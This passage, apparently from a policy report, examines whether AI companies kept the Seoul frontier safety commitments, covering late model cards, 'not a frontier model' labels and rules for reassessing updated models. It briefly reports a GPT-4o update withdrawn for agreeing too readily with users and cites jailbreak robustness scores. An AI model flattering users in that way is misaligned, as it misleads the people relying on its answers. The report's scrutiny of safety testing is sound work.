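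If Google tested the new model only after releasing it, its assessment of severe risk at release was a forecast based on an older model. Paragraph I requires companies to "assess the risks", and a reasoned forecast is a kind of assessment. Google's forecast also turned out to be correct. But Google writes that it tests both at regular intervals and after "exceptional capability jumps", and it had presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as a large step forward. By its own method, it had good reason to test the new model directly before hundreds of millions of people could use it.

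Google therefore probably complied with paragraph I on a lenient reading, but whether it complied on a strict reading depends on dates it hasn't published. The "experimental" label matters only for the strict reading. If the experimental release was not a deployment, Google had until the production launch to finish the assessment, and it completed the tests in its model card well before then.

The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison fits a company that skipped its tests much better than one that tested the brakes and published the results three weeks later. The public evidence doesn't show which is closer to what Google did about severe risks.

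### Outside testing before release

Paragraph I asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", including those by their home governments and bodies these governments consider suitable. The organisers' paper faulted Google for leaving outside testing out of its first model card. More seriously, Google told TIME when the letter was published that the UK institute had received the model only after its release.

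Google can defend itself on the wording of the commitments, which don't give the UK institute a right to see models before release. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the choice of evaluators to the company, and the British government isn't Google's home government, because Google's parent company is American. But the institute exists largely to find dangers before the public is exposed to them, and in its August statement Google cited the institute's checks as evidence of rigour without mentioning in that sentence that they began after the launch.

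Even if the UK institute had no early access, other outside testers might have had it, contrary to what one commenter in the online discussion inferred. A company might well send a model to a contractor before a government, and the dates for Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis are not public.

Those dates matter most for chemical weapons. Google writes in the card that its own staff did not run open-ended assessments of chemical risk, in which experts judge detailed answers, and that the external testers covered chemistry. Google's staff did use multiple-choice questions on chemistry, but these only test whether a model has some of the knowledge an attacker would need. If the external testers began after 25 March, nobody had done an open-ended chemical assessment of the model when it became public.

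### Silence about who tested the model

Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. PauseAI claims that Google "explicitly violated" this by not stating whether governments were involved, even after reporters asked. The open letter emphasizes this charge most and cites paragraph VIII in its first lines.

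The duty does not depend on deployment, so labelling a release "experimental" does not exempt it. The words "if at all" don't excuse silence either, because a company that doesn't answer the question hasn't explained anything. Google's first model card omitted external testing, and its April update mentioned testers but did not name them or refer to governments. According to PauseAI, the later technical reports up to June were no clearer. Google gave its answer to a magazine in August, five months after the release.

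The charge that Google violated paragraph VIII is the best supported of all the charges, though "explicitly violated" is too strong. The paragraph has no deadline and doesn't mention individual releases, so it can reasonably be read as a duty of the company as a whole, which a general description of its practices would satisfy. But even a general description should have told readers whether government institutes test Gemini models before or after release, and Google wouldn't answer that question for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April.

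The online discussion of the letter reached much the same conclusion. A critic of the campaign first objected that Google "didn't necessarily even break a commitment", because the promise to report has no date, and that Meta and xAI were doing far worse. Others pointed to paragraphs I and VIII and to what Google had told TIME about the UK institute. The critic then apologised for commenting without having read everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, but suggested that these particular commitments might not be worth caring much about. The points about outside testing changed the critic's mind, not the late model card.

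### Deep research and Grok 4

Other signatories published late without any experimental label. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that carries out research tasks for users. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing", but published the report 22 days after the release, the same delay as for Google's first card. The Seoul footnote covers systems as well as models, so OpenAI couldn't have argued that deep research was exempt because it was a product built on a model, and would have had to use the same defence as Google.

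xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. On 29 August, TIME reported that the company had yet to release any safety report for it. That is good evidence that no report accompanied the launch, and weaker evidence of how long the gap lasted, since it rests on a single press report. xAI's position was worse than OpenAI's in one respect. While a company publishes nothing, outsiders have only its word, if that, for whether it carried out the assessment that paragraph I requires before deployment.

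If late reporting breaches the commitments, at least three signatories breached them within about half a year. By that standard, the lawmakers' complaint that Google would be "among the first to abandon" the standards was fair, though OpenAI breached them before Google did. The similarity of the cases also suggests that the "experimental" label was more Google's explanation for its late reporting than the cause of it. Companies were launching products faster than they were writing up their safety tests.

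### Previews and limited releases since 2025

Google had begun to use a different kind of early release before the lawmakers wrote to it. In May 2025, *Gemini 2.5*, Google's update on the model series, introduced Deep Think, an "experimental" mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google said Deep Think was "defining the frontier", so it gave access to trusted testers first to allow extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August. Google thus used "experimental" for both a release to the whole public in March and a restricted trial in May, which is another reason to look at who has access.

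Google gave the same month for the model card and the release of its next main model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is marked "Published / Model Release: November 2025", and Google's public list dates the card to 18 November.

In 2026 Google made the restricted stage a regular part of launching its strongest models. On 30 September it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google published an article on its safety work the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's list dates the latest update to Argon's model card to 13 October, so an earlier version may have existed.

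Google also issued a long report that month, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and another on the programme that gives trusted partners early access. This is a large improvement on the six or eight pages that Google published three weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report partly meets the lawmakers' third demand, but it meets that demand in full only if the sections on external testing name the testers and give the dates of their work.

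Gemini 4 Carbon followed the same pattern. Google announced it on 28 October and at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that a broader release would follow once Google had gathered feedback and worked on the model's guardrails. On 10 November, again after 13 days, Google opened it to developers and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). *Gemini 4 Carbon* (TrustList, 2026), a software directory's summary of the launch, adds that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. If so, a government had a chance to examine Carbon before the public could use it, whereas the UK institute had no such chance with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

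Google's reasons for holding Carbon back closely resemble Doshi's explanation from April 2025, which was to release the model in a limited way, learn from users, improve it, then launch. In 2026 the release really was limited. A limited release before launch also makes sense for a model good at finding security flaws, because it gives defenders some time to repair their software before attackers can use the same tool.

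Carbon was still frontier AI on 28 October. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it 59 points on its index of general ability, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra. The defenders who received it were outsiders who presumably used it on their own software, not only to evaluate it for Google. Under paragraph I, Google had to assess Carbon before the first defenders got access and could not wait until 10 November to do so, although a lighter assessment might have been enough for so small a group.

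Google DeepMind's current safety framework could allow more delay, because its exception for low-risk external deployments might let Google postpone the full assessment of a model like Carbon until the public launch. An open launch like Gemini 2.5 Pro's doesn't qualify for the exception, so in practice the framework matches most of the definition the lawmakers asked for. Anthropic and xAI likewise tie some of their firmest promises to public release, which leaves room for argument about whether those promises cover a strong model that only chosen partners can use.

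How public reporting should work during a limited release remains unsettled. A version of Google's list that runs to 5 November has no entry for Carbon, which the first defenders could get eight days earlier. Google may have documented the model elsewhere. Such a delay does less harm than the one in 2025, because most people without a report don't have access to the model either. The defenders do need to know its limitations, but Google can tell them privately.

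California's SB 53 may be stricter, because it requires the report by the time a model is released to outsiders, unless the release is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google's 2025 account of its experimental releases reads as if it were written to fit that exception, although it came before the law. It would be hard to persuade a court that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of free users mainly to evaluate it. A release to a small group of security teams is a less clear case, but if they mainly use the model to repair their own systems, the report would be due when they get access.

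## Can a company exclude a new model by calling it "not a frontier model"?

If a company calls a model "not a frontier model", the Seoul duties for individual models never apply to it, whereas calling a release "experimental" can at most postpone a company's duties. In February 2025, OpenAI said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, and in April it said the same of GPT-4.1. It published a full safety report on GPT-4.5 but none on GPT-4.1.

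### GPT-4.5 and the deleted line

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), the company called it "our largest and best model for chat yet". In the first version of the system card, however, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model). The company's reasons were that GPT-4.5 had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and that it scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of OpenAI's tests for severe risks.

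Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that OpenAI deleted the line within hours, "for reasons unclear". Two former employees told him that OpenAI had meant the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the expected leap in ability. If so, OpenAI set out to build a frontier model and decided only after seeing the results that the model wasn't one.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, disagreed with the deleted line. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, he pointed out that it was the biggest model the public had ever been able to test and concluded that "GPT-4.5 is a frontier model". But the Seoul footnote compares capabilities, so size is a weak argument. Lambert placed GPT-4.5 in the middle of the pack on most coding and technical tests.

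The label had little practical effect, because OpenAI treated GPT-4.5 much as it would have treated a frontier model. It ran its severe-risk tests throughout training and again on the finished model. The evaluator METR and the safety organisation Apollo Research also tested it. OpenAI rated the overall risk "medium", partly because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* page, that was the highest rating at which the company's rules then allowed deployment.

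### GPT-4.1 and the missing report

On 14 April OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, for software developers, without a safety report. Programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that GPT-4.1 had already been available for two weeks under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

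This was a change from OpenAI's earlier practice. Two months earlier, OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". Its examples included the image generator DALL·E 3 and the video generator Sora, which the Seoul footnote doesn't cover because they aren't general-purpose models. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, which it was recommending to developers as the replacement for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had a system card, but OpenAI announced that it would remove that model from its developer service in July because GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key capabilities and much cheaper.

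An OpenAI spokesperson cited two documents to explain the company's reasons, according to the CyberScoop article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. One was the scope clause of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. But OpenAI published that version of the framework on 15 April, the day after it launched GPT-4.1. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes them as the first launch under the new version.

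Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the update had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a company trains further. CyberScoop described GPT-4.1 as a fine-tuned model. If that is right, the older, stricter rule may have applied on the day GPT-4.1 launched. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped the requirement.

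The other document was the White House pledge of July 2023, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces. Unlike the Seoul footnote, that pledge excludes models that only match the best existing ones, so the spokesperson's answer did not settle whether the Seoul text covered GPT-4.1.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave fuller reasons on 14 May, quoted in Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?* (2025). He wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and no new modalities (types of input or output, such as sound or images), and that it was no more intelligent than o3. The first reason would have mattered under the 2023 definition by Shevlane and colleagues, but the Seoul footnote doesn't require novelty. The second reason concerns capability, which is relevant, but the Seoul test is whether a model matches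 the most advanced models, not whether it surpasses them.

OpenAI also called GPT-4.1 "a specialized model" for coding and following instructions. That description can't exclude it from the Seoul commitments either, because the model plainly performs "a wide variety of tasks". *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* describes customers using it for tax questions, legal documents and financial data, and reports its results on science, mathematics and long videos.

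### Was o3 a fair comparison?

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. The public therefore could not yet use o3, which Heidecke later named as the standard, when GPT-4.1 launched. If a new model has to be compared with models already on the market, o3 was the wrong comparison for GPT-4.1.

This is less damaging for OpenAI because a version of o3 had been running inside deep research since February, and the Seoul footnote compares systems as well as models. Heidecke was also writing on the day OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, where o3 had been available for four weeks, so his comparison was accurate for that second release. Even without o3, OpenAI could have made its point in April, because o1 and o3-mini were already better than GPT-4.1 at mathematics and science.

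### What critics said and what OpenAI published next

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models. In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, judged that GPT-4.1 added very little risk to what was already available, but wrote that he could not find any mention of safety concerns about it from OpenAI. He thought a single sentence saying the model had passed the usual tests would have helped, and added, "I also hate the precedent this sets."

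Mowshowitz also argued that making a model cheaper and faster makes some harmful uses newly practical or profitable, even if the model is no cleverer. GPT-4.1 cost developers 26 per cent less than GPT-4o for a typical request and could take in about eight times as much text at once. The Seoul footnote doesn't mention cost, so a company could cut the price of a dangerous ability tenfold without bringing the cheaper model under the commitments.

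SplxAI, an outside company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, did some of the missing work. It ran more than 1,000 simulated cases on a financial-advice chatbot and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Some of that gap came from reusing instructions written for the older model, and results improved after the testers spent four or five hours rewriting them. These were ordinary commercial risks, far from the severe risks that the Seoul text is mainly about, but system cards exist to report limitations like this one.

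OpenAI partly responded on 14 May, 30 days after the launch, by opening a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. Asia Business Daily's *Irrelevant Answers... OpenAI to Continuously Disclose AI Model Safety Assessments* reports that the hub shows scores for harmful content, invented facts and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). OpenAI promised to keep the hub up to date, whereas system cards describe a model at launch.

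eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 had a poor score on the hub, 0.23 out of 1 on StrongReject, a test of how safely a model behaves against the most effective known jailbreaks. OpenAI's system cards had reported 0.37 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for GPT-4.5 and 0.97 for o3. Developers had been building on GPT-4.1 for a month before they could see this score. The hub categories listed in the press also leave out weapons and cyberattacks, which took up much of the GPT-4.5 card, so the hub replaced only part of what a card would have contained.

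### The four readings applied

Whether OpenAI was entitled to its label depends on how one reads the Seoul footnote. The scores below are percentages from the appendix to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 announcement. The GPT-4o column is for the November 2024 version.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7 | 48.1 | 74.3 | 87.3 | 13.1 |
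| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5 | 66.3 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 46.0 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 49.3 | 33.2 |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 37.3 | 35.1 | 32.1 | 18.0 | 32.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.8 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 86.9 | 85.7 |

On the overall reading, which compares a model's general ability with the best in the industry, the exclusion holds for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 trailed o1 by almost 38 points in mathematics. On the software-repair test it scored 38 per cent against 62.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*. GPT-4.1 was closer on that test, almost eight points behind Claude, but it was far behind the reasoning models in mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released three weeks earlier, also beat GPT-4.1 by 51.9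 to 38.3 on a test of following instructions over a long conversation.

The result for GPT-4.5 is a little less certain than those figures suggest, because Lambert expected it to come first on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes on their answers. If general ability were judged by what ordinary users prefer, GPT-4.5 might have been at the frontier.

The single-capability reading covers both models, so OpenAI could not exclude either under it. GPT-4.5 answered 78 per cent of questions about people correctly on OpenAI's PersonQA test, compared with 55 per cent for o1, and Lambert considered this the best result by any model. OpenAI claimed a "state-of-the-art result" for GPT-4.1 on questions about long videos. Neither skill has much to do with building weapons or escaping human control, so this reading is too broad.

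If a company compares a new model only with its own best, whether the commitments cover GPT-4.1 depends on the choice of tests. On science and software repair alone, GPT-4.1 averages 60.5, ahead of o1 and 2.8 points behind o3-mini, so the commitments would cover it if they allowed for a small shortfall. Adding mathematics widens the gap with o3-mini to 14.9 points. GPT-4.5 trails o3-mini by 9.5 points on the two tests and 23.2 on all three. OpenAI could call it "our strongest GPT model" only by leaving its reasoning models out of the comparison.

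On the May 2024 reading, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 are both clearly covered. GPT-4o was among the best models when the companies signed, and both models beat the later version of it on every test in the table.

The text best supports the overall reading, so OpenAI was probably right that the commitments covered neither model, but it didn't demonstrate this. As Mowshowitz noticed, its launch charts for GPT-4.1 compared the model only with other OpenAI models, so they couldn't show where the industry's frontier was.

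In February, OpenAI classified GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model based on its own tests and published the results, so readers who disagreed with the label still had the evidence. In April, it gave the same classification as its reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1. Outsiders could see from ordinary benchmarks that GPT-4.1 was not the best model overall, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had checked it for dangerous skills. A company that wants others to accept the label has to publish some of the evaluations that the label would excuse it from publishing.

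### Small, cheap and specialised models since 2025

OpenAI dealt with its next generation of small models differently. The *GPT-5 System Card* concentrates on the two main models and puts evaluations of the others in an appendix. One of these is gpt-5-thinking-nano, which the card presents as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano. This approach is sensible for a family of models released together, since the small versions need only a few extra pages. It works less well for a cheap model that a company launches on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

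The label now also has legal meanings, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework relies partly on California's threshold of 10^26 operations. That threshold could reverse the rankings of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best coding score at the time, but Anthropic told Lambert after he published his article that it was not a 10^26 model. Lambert estimated that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, so it is more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to exceed the threshold. A company can therefore truthfully say that a model is "not a frontier model" under Californian law even though the Seoul commitments cover it.

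Other signatories could make the same argument. xAI's framework doesn't define "frontier," and Google has made its screening of weaker models optional.

Specialised models are harder to classify than small ones, because they can lead the industry in one field and trail it elsewhere. In its *Model Release Notes* for March 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.4 as "a single frontier model" that took over the "industry-leading coding capabilities" of GPT-5.3-Codex. If frontier status depends on overall ability, a coding model like GPT-5.3-Codex qualifies only if its other abilities keep up. Skill with code is much more closely related to the severe risks named at Seoul than skill with long videos is, since someone who can find and repair flaws in software can often exploit them too. A signatory that called such a model "not frontier" because it was mediocre at science might be interpreting the wording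 correctly but still excluding a model that could help with serious cyberattacks.

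## When does an updated model need a new risk assessment?

Companies keep changing their models after launch. They train them further, rewrite the hidden instructions that set their tone, connect them to new tools and adjust how long they reason before answering. According to OpenAI's release notes, between 22 January and 16 March 2026 the company updated the personality and then the style of its GPT-5.2 Instant chat model, replaced it with GPT-5.3 Instant and then updated that model too. So even if a company properly assessed a frontier model before launch, people may be using a rather different one a few months later.

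### What the Seoul text implies about updates

The Seoul commitments contain nothing about new versions or fine-tuning. In AGORA's copy, the word "updates" occurs only where companies promise to explain changes in their approach to safety. Paragraph I requires an assessment before a company deploys "that model or system", so whether an updated version needs a new assessment depends largely on whether it counts as a new model or the same one.

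The drafters are unlikely to have meant every updated version to count as a new model, since a company would then have to do a full assessment even for a change in tone. They are also unlikely to have meant all versions to count as the same model, because the company could then improve it step by step for years while relying on the launch assessment, subject only to the vaguer duty to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle".

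Paragraph I also lists what an assessment should consider: the model's capabilities, the context in which the company develops and deploys it, and how well the safeguards work. All of these can change after launch. Further training can raise capabilities, and letting customers fine-tune a model changes the context. A newly discovered jailbreak weakens the safeguards even if the company has changed nothing. If such a change makes the old conclusion doubtful, the company no longer has an assessment of the model people are using. The phrase "across the AI lifecycle" therefore implies that an assessment can become outdated, but the text doesn't specify how much change it takes.

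An update can also bring a model under the commitments for the first time. If a company launches a middling model and improves it until it matches the best in the industry, the improved version is frontier AI, and the company has to assess its risks before release.

### The triggers companies wrote for themselves

Anthropic's 2025 policy, version 2.2, had the most exact rule. Anthropic ran a preliminary check on new and existing models, and a comprehensive assessment on any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed comprehensively. A model met that standard if it showed a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If neither condition applied, the company considered further testing unnecessary, although the staff member in charge of the policy could still order it.

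Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. If better algorithms make a new model perform as well as the old one would have with four times the computation, effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the company spent no more on training. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining. For improvements after pretraining, it counted calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect.

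The pace of progress determined which limit came first. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic describes a hypothetical year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would apply first. If two years of such progress happened in one, effective compute would rise 81-fold, and the fourfold limit would apply after less than four months.

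Anthropic originally set the time limit at three months. It raised the limit to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. This is a fair objection to any rule that requires a full assessment for every update.

Naver, the South Korean internet company, has a similar rule. METR quoted the company in December 2025 as aiming to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has risen sixfold, with computing power as an indicator of performance.

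Google DeepMind relies on judgement instead of a numerical threshold. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, it reassessed a model's risks if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, it repeats the full assessment only if it also believes that the gain could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. This rule is narrower, since a version could improve a great deal at translation without affecting the case for its safety. To decide whether a full assessment is needed, Google DeepMind checks versions of a model as each round of post-training ends, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter forms of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

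Amazon's rule, as METR quoted it, is to re-evaluate a deployed model before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The company has to judge how large an update is before testing it, and can misjudge this.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), updated in February, requires the screening tests at least every six months for models in scope. It also requires them after fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, whether that model was Microsoft's or another company's. If the original used 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. A model that has already had the deeper assessment gets another one if its risks change materially, for example because customers can now fine-tune it.

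OpenAI's rule covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. The wording oddly excludes large gains that OpenAI expected, although the framework's general clause on plausible danger might still cover them. The rule also covers changes outside the model, such as a major new feature, if they make the existing reports on capabilities or safeguards inapplicable.

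In its separate legal framework of May 2026, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". With this record, the company would know in advance which changes should prompt a new assessment.

| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Measured from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Replaced in 2026 |
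| Anthropic, current | Report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable public model | All models whose main risks it has analysed publicly | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Google | Material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risks | Last version with a full assessment | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Six months, heavy fine-tuning or a material change in risk | Original model's computation, for fine-tuning | February 2026 |
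| OpenAI | Unexpectedly large gains, or changed conditions of use | No baseline given | April 2025, rewrite reported in August 2026 |
| Naver | Three months, or a sixfold rise in performance | No baseline given | As quoted in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Major updates that could improve capabilities | No baseline given | As quoted in December 2025 |

### Small updates add up

The baseline in the third column can matter more than the size of the trigger. Suppose a company fully assesses a model and then releases a series of updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.5.

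| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| Third | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Fourth | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| Fifth | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |

If the company compares each update with the version before it, the gain is always 1.5 times and a fourfold trigger never applies. If it compares each update with the last model it fully assessed, the fourth update passes the trigger, because four gains of 1.5 times multiply to about 5.1. Assessing that update would reset the count, so the next full assessment would be due at the eighth update, when the model would be at about 26 times the starting point. A sixfold trigger like Naver's would first apply at the fifth update, if Naver also compares each update with the last model it fully assessed.

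A time limit also covers some of this growth. With an update every two months, Anthropic's six-month limit would have applied at the third update, before the fourfold limit. With monthly updates, the fourfold limit would have applied first, in the fourth month.

Anthropic's 2025 policy and Google's current one both measure change from the last full assessment, so small updates can't add up indefinitely without triggering a new one. Amazon's wording is weaker, since a company could honestly describe each of the five updates as minor. OpenAI's item on incremental updates has the same problem, but its general clause is safer because it depends on whether a model might reach a fixed danger threshold.

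Microsoft's rule on fine-tuning leaves a similar question open, because the framework doesn't specify whether to add up the computation from successive rounds. Three rounds that each used 15 per cent of the original computation would total 45 per cent, well over the limit of a third, but no single round would reach it. The six-month screening would probably catch the resulting model anyway.

Under Anthropic's current rule, the company compares a new public model with every model whose main risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card, so the baseline moves with each new analysis. The baseline should move if Anthropic publishes a serious analysis of each update, because every update has then been examined. Otherwise, a long series of updates could get only brief analyses until the next scheduled Risk Report. The delay is limited because that report has to cover all public models.

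The Seoul text doesn't say which earlier version an updated model should be compared with, but only the last assessed version fits paragraph I. An old assessment can substitute for a new one only while it still describes the current model fairly well, and comparing the current model with a more recent but unassessed version can't establish that. A signatory doesn't need to repeat every test for each update, but it does need a quick check against the last version it tested properly.

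### What OpenAI tested again for GPT-5.1

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 with a short supplement to an earlier model's system card, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The addendum covers two versions of the model, one for conversation and one that reasons for longer. OpenAI repeated its tests for harmful content, jailbreaks and harmful requests that include images. It also ran two checks it had recently added to its standard set, on mental health and on unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot.

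For severe risks, OpenAI reused much of its work on GPT-5. It continued to treat the model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry and kept the same safeguards. For cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, it tested near-final versions and concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching the "High" level.

Reusing the biology result was partly reasonable, because OpenAI was already applying the safeguards for "High" and a test confirming that level would have changed nothing. But a model reaches the next level, "Critical", if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. The addendum reports no new biology results, so readers have to trust that GPT-5.1 had not moved closer to that level. A sentence on how far the model was from "Critical" would have helped, and paragraph II of the Seoul commitments calls for companies to monitor that distance.

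The ordinary safety results also depended on which earlier version was used for comparison. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant on all the harmful-content tests. It did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI had released the October version less than six weeks earlier, specifically to improve responses to people in distress. Early measurements from live use pointed to a slight improvement on mental health, but with low statistical confidence. To its credit, OpenAI published both comparisons, since the August one alone would have shown an improvement in every category.

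These setbacks would not have set off most of the triggers in the table above, which are based on increases in capability. An update can make a model more likely to help with something harmful without changing its abilities. The Seoul text covers this better, since an assessment under paragraph I has to consider safeguards as well as capabilities.

Anthropic and Google have handled intermediate releases in other ways. Anthropic wrote a new sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Google's model card for the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the March version's cyberattack test results. Readers couldn't safely assume that those results still held.

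### Changes without a new card

Some changes affect how a system behaves without altering the model. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two of its settings, and by mistake also reduced it at a third, called Extended. It made another small cut to the Standard setting on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. The release notes list these changes in an entry dated 4 February, so a customer who relied on Extended could have received weaker answers for more than three weeks without knowing why.

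These cuts probably didn't require a new risk assessment. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, provides for testing dangerous capabilities at "the highest-capability tier of system settings", and a result at the highest setting should cover the lower ones. The cuts matter more for the promise to report capabilities and limitations publicly, because benchmark scores from launch might no longer have reflected the product's performance.

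In June 2025 OpenAI launched o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. Reviewers preferred its answers to o3's in every category tested, and it beat o3 on benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI didn't publish a separate system card for o3-pro. It referred readers to the eight-week-old o3 card because both products used the same underlying model.

That reason isn't enough, because the Seoul commitments apply to systems as well as models. o3-pro was a stronger system than o3 and, by OpenAI's account, a version of its "most intelligent model", so it was very likely frontier AI in its own right. OpenAI therefore needed an assessment that covered it. The April tests would be enough if they gave o3 as much thinking time as o3-pro had, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether they did.

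Two episodes from 2025 show why even modest updates need some checking. On 29 April OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because the model agreed too readily with users. On 6 June it withdrew a version of o4-mini released less than a week earlier, which was meant to improve the length of answers, because automated monitoring had detected more harmful-content flags. Neither update was meant to make the model more dangerous, and a rule based on capability alone would probably have missed both. Monitoring caught the o4-mini problem within days, which suggests that for small changes, good monitoring and a quick way to reverse them may be more useful than a long test beforehand. But monitoring is a poor substitute for testing beforehand when a single misuse could cause a catastrophe.

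### What the law requires for modified models

California's SB 53 requires a report from a large developer when it deploys a new frontier model or, as METR quotes the law, "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is large enough. Google's current framework uses a two-part test to determine whether Google has made "a substantial modification", which is nearly the same phrase. Companies still decide which modifications count, as they do under the Seoul commitments, but they have to publish their criteria beforehand, and the state can hold them to those criteria.

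The Seoul text leaves open whether an update creates a new model, but in the EU an update by the original developer normally doesn't. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, quotes the European Commission's guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes whatever the provider later develops from that run. The guidelines still require companies to assess risks continuously throughout that lifecycle.

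The EU's Code of Practice sets specific occasions for carrying out the continuous duty. A company that has signed the Code must repeat the full assessment it made before market launch if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". It must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

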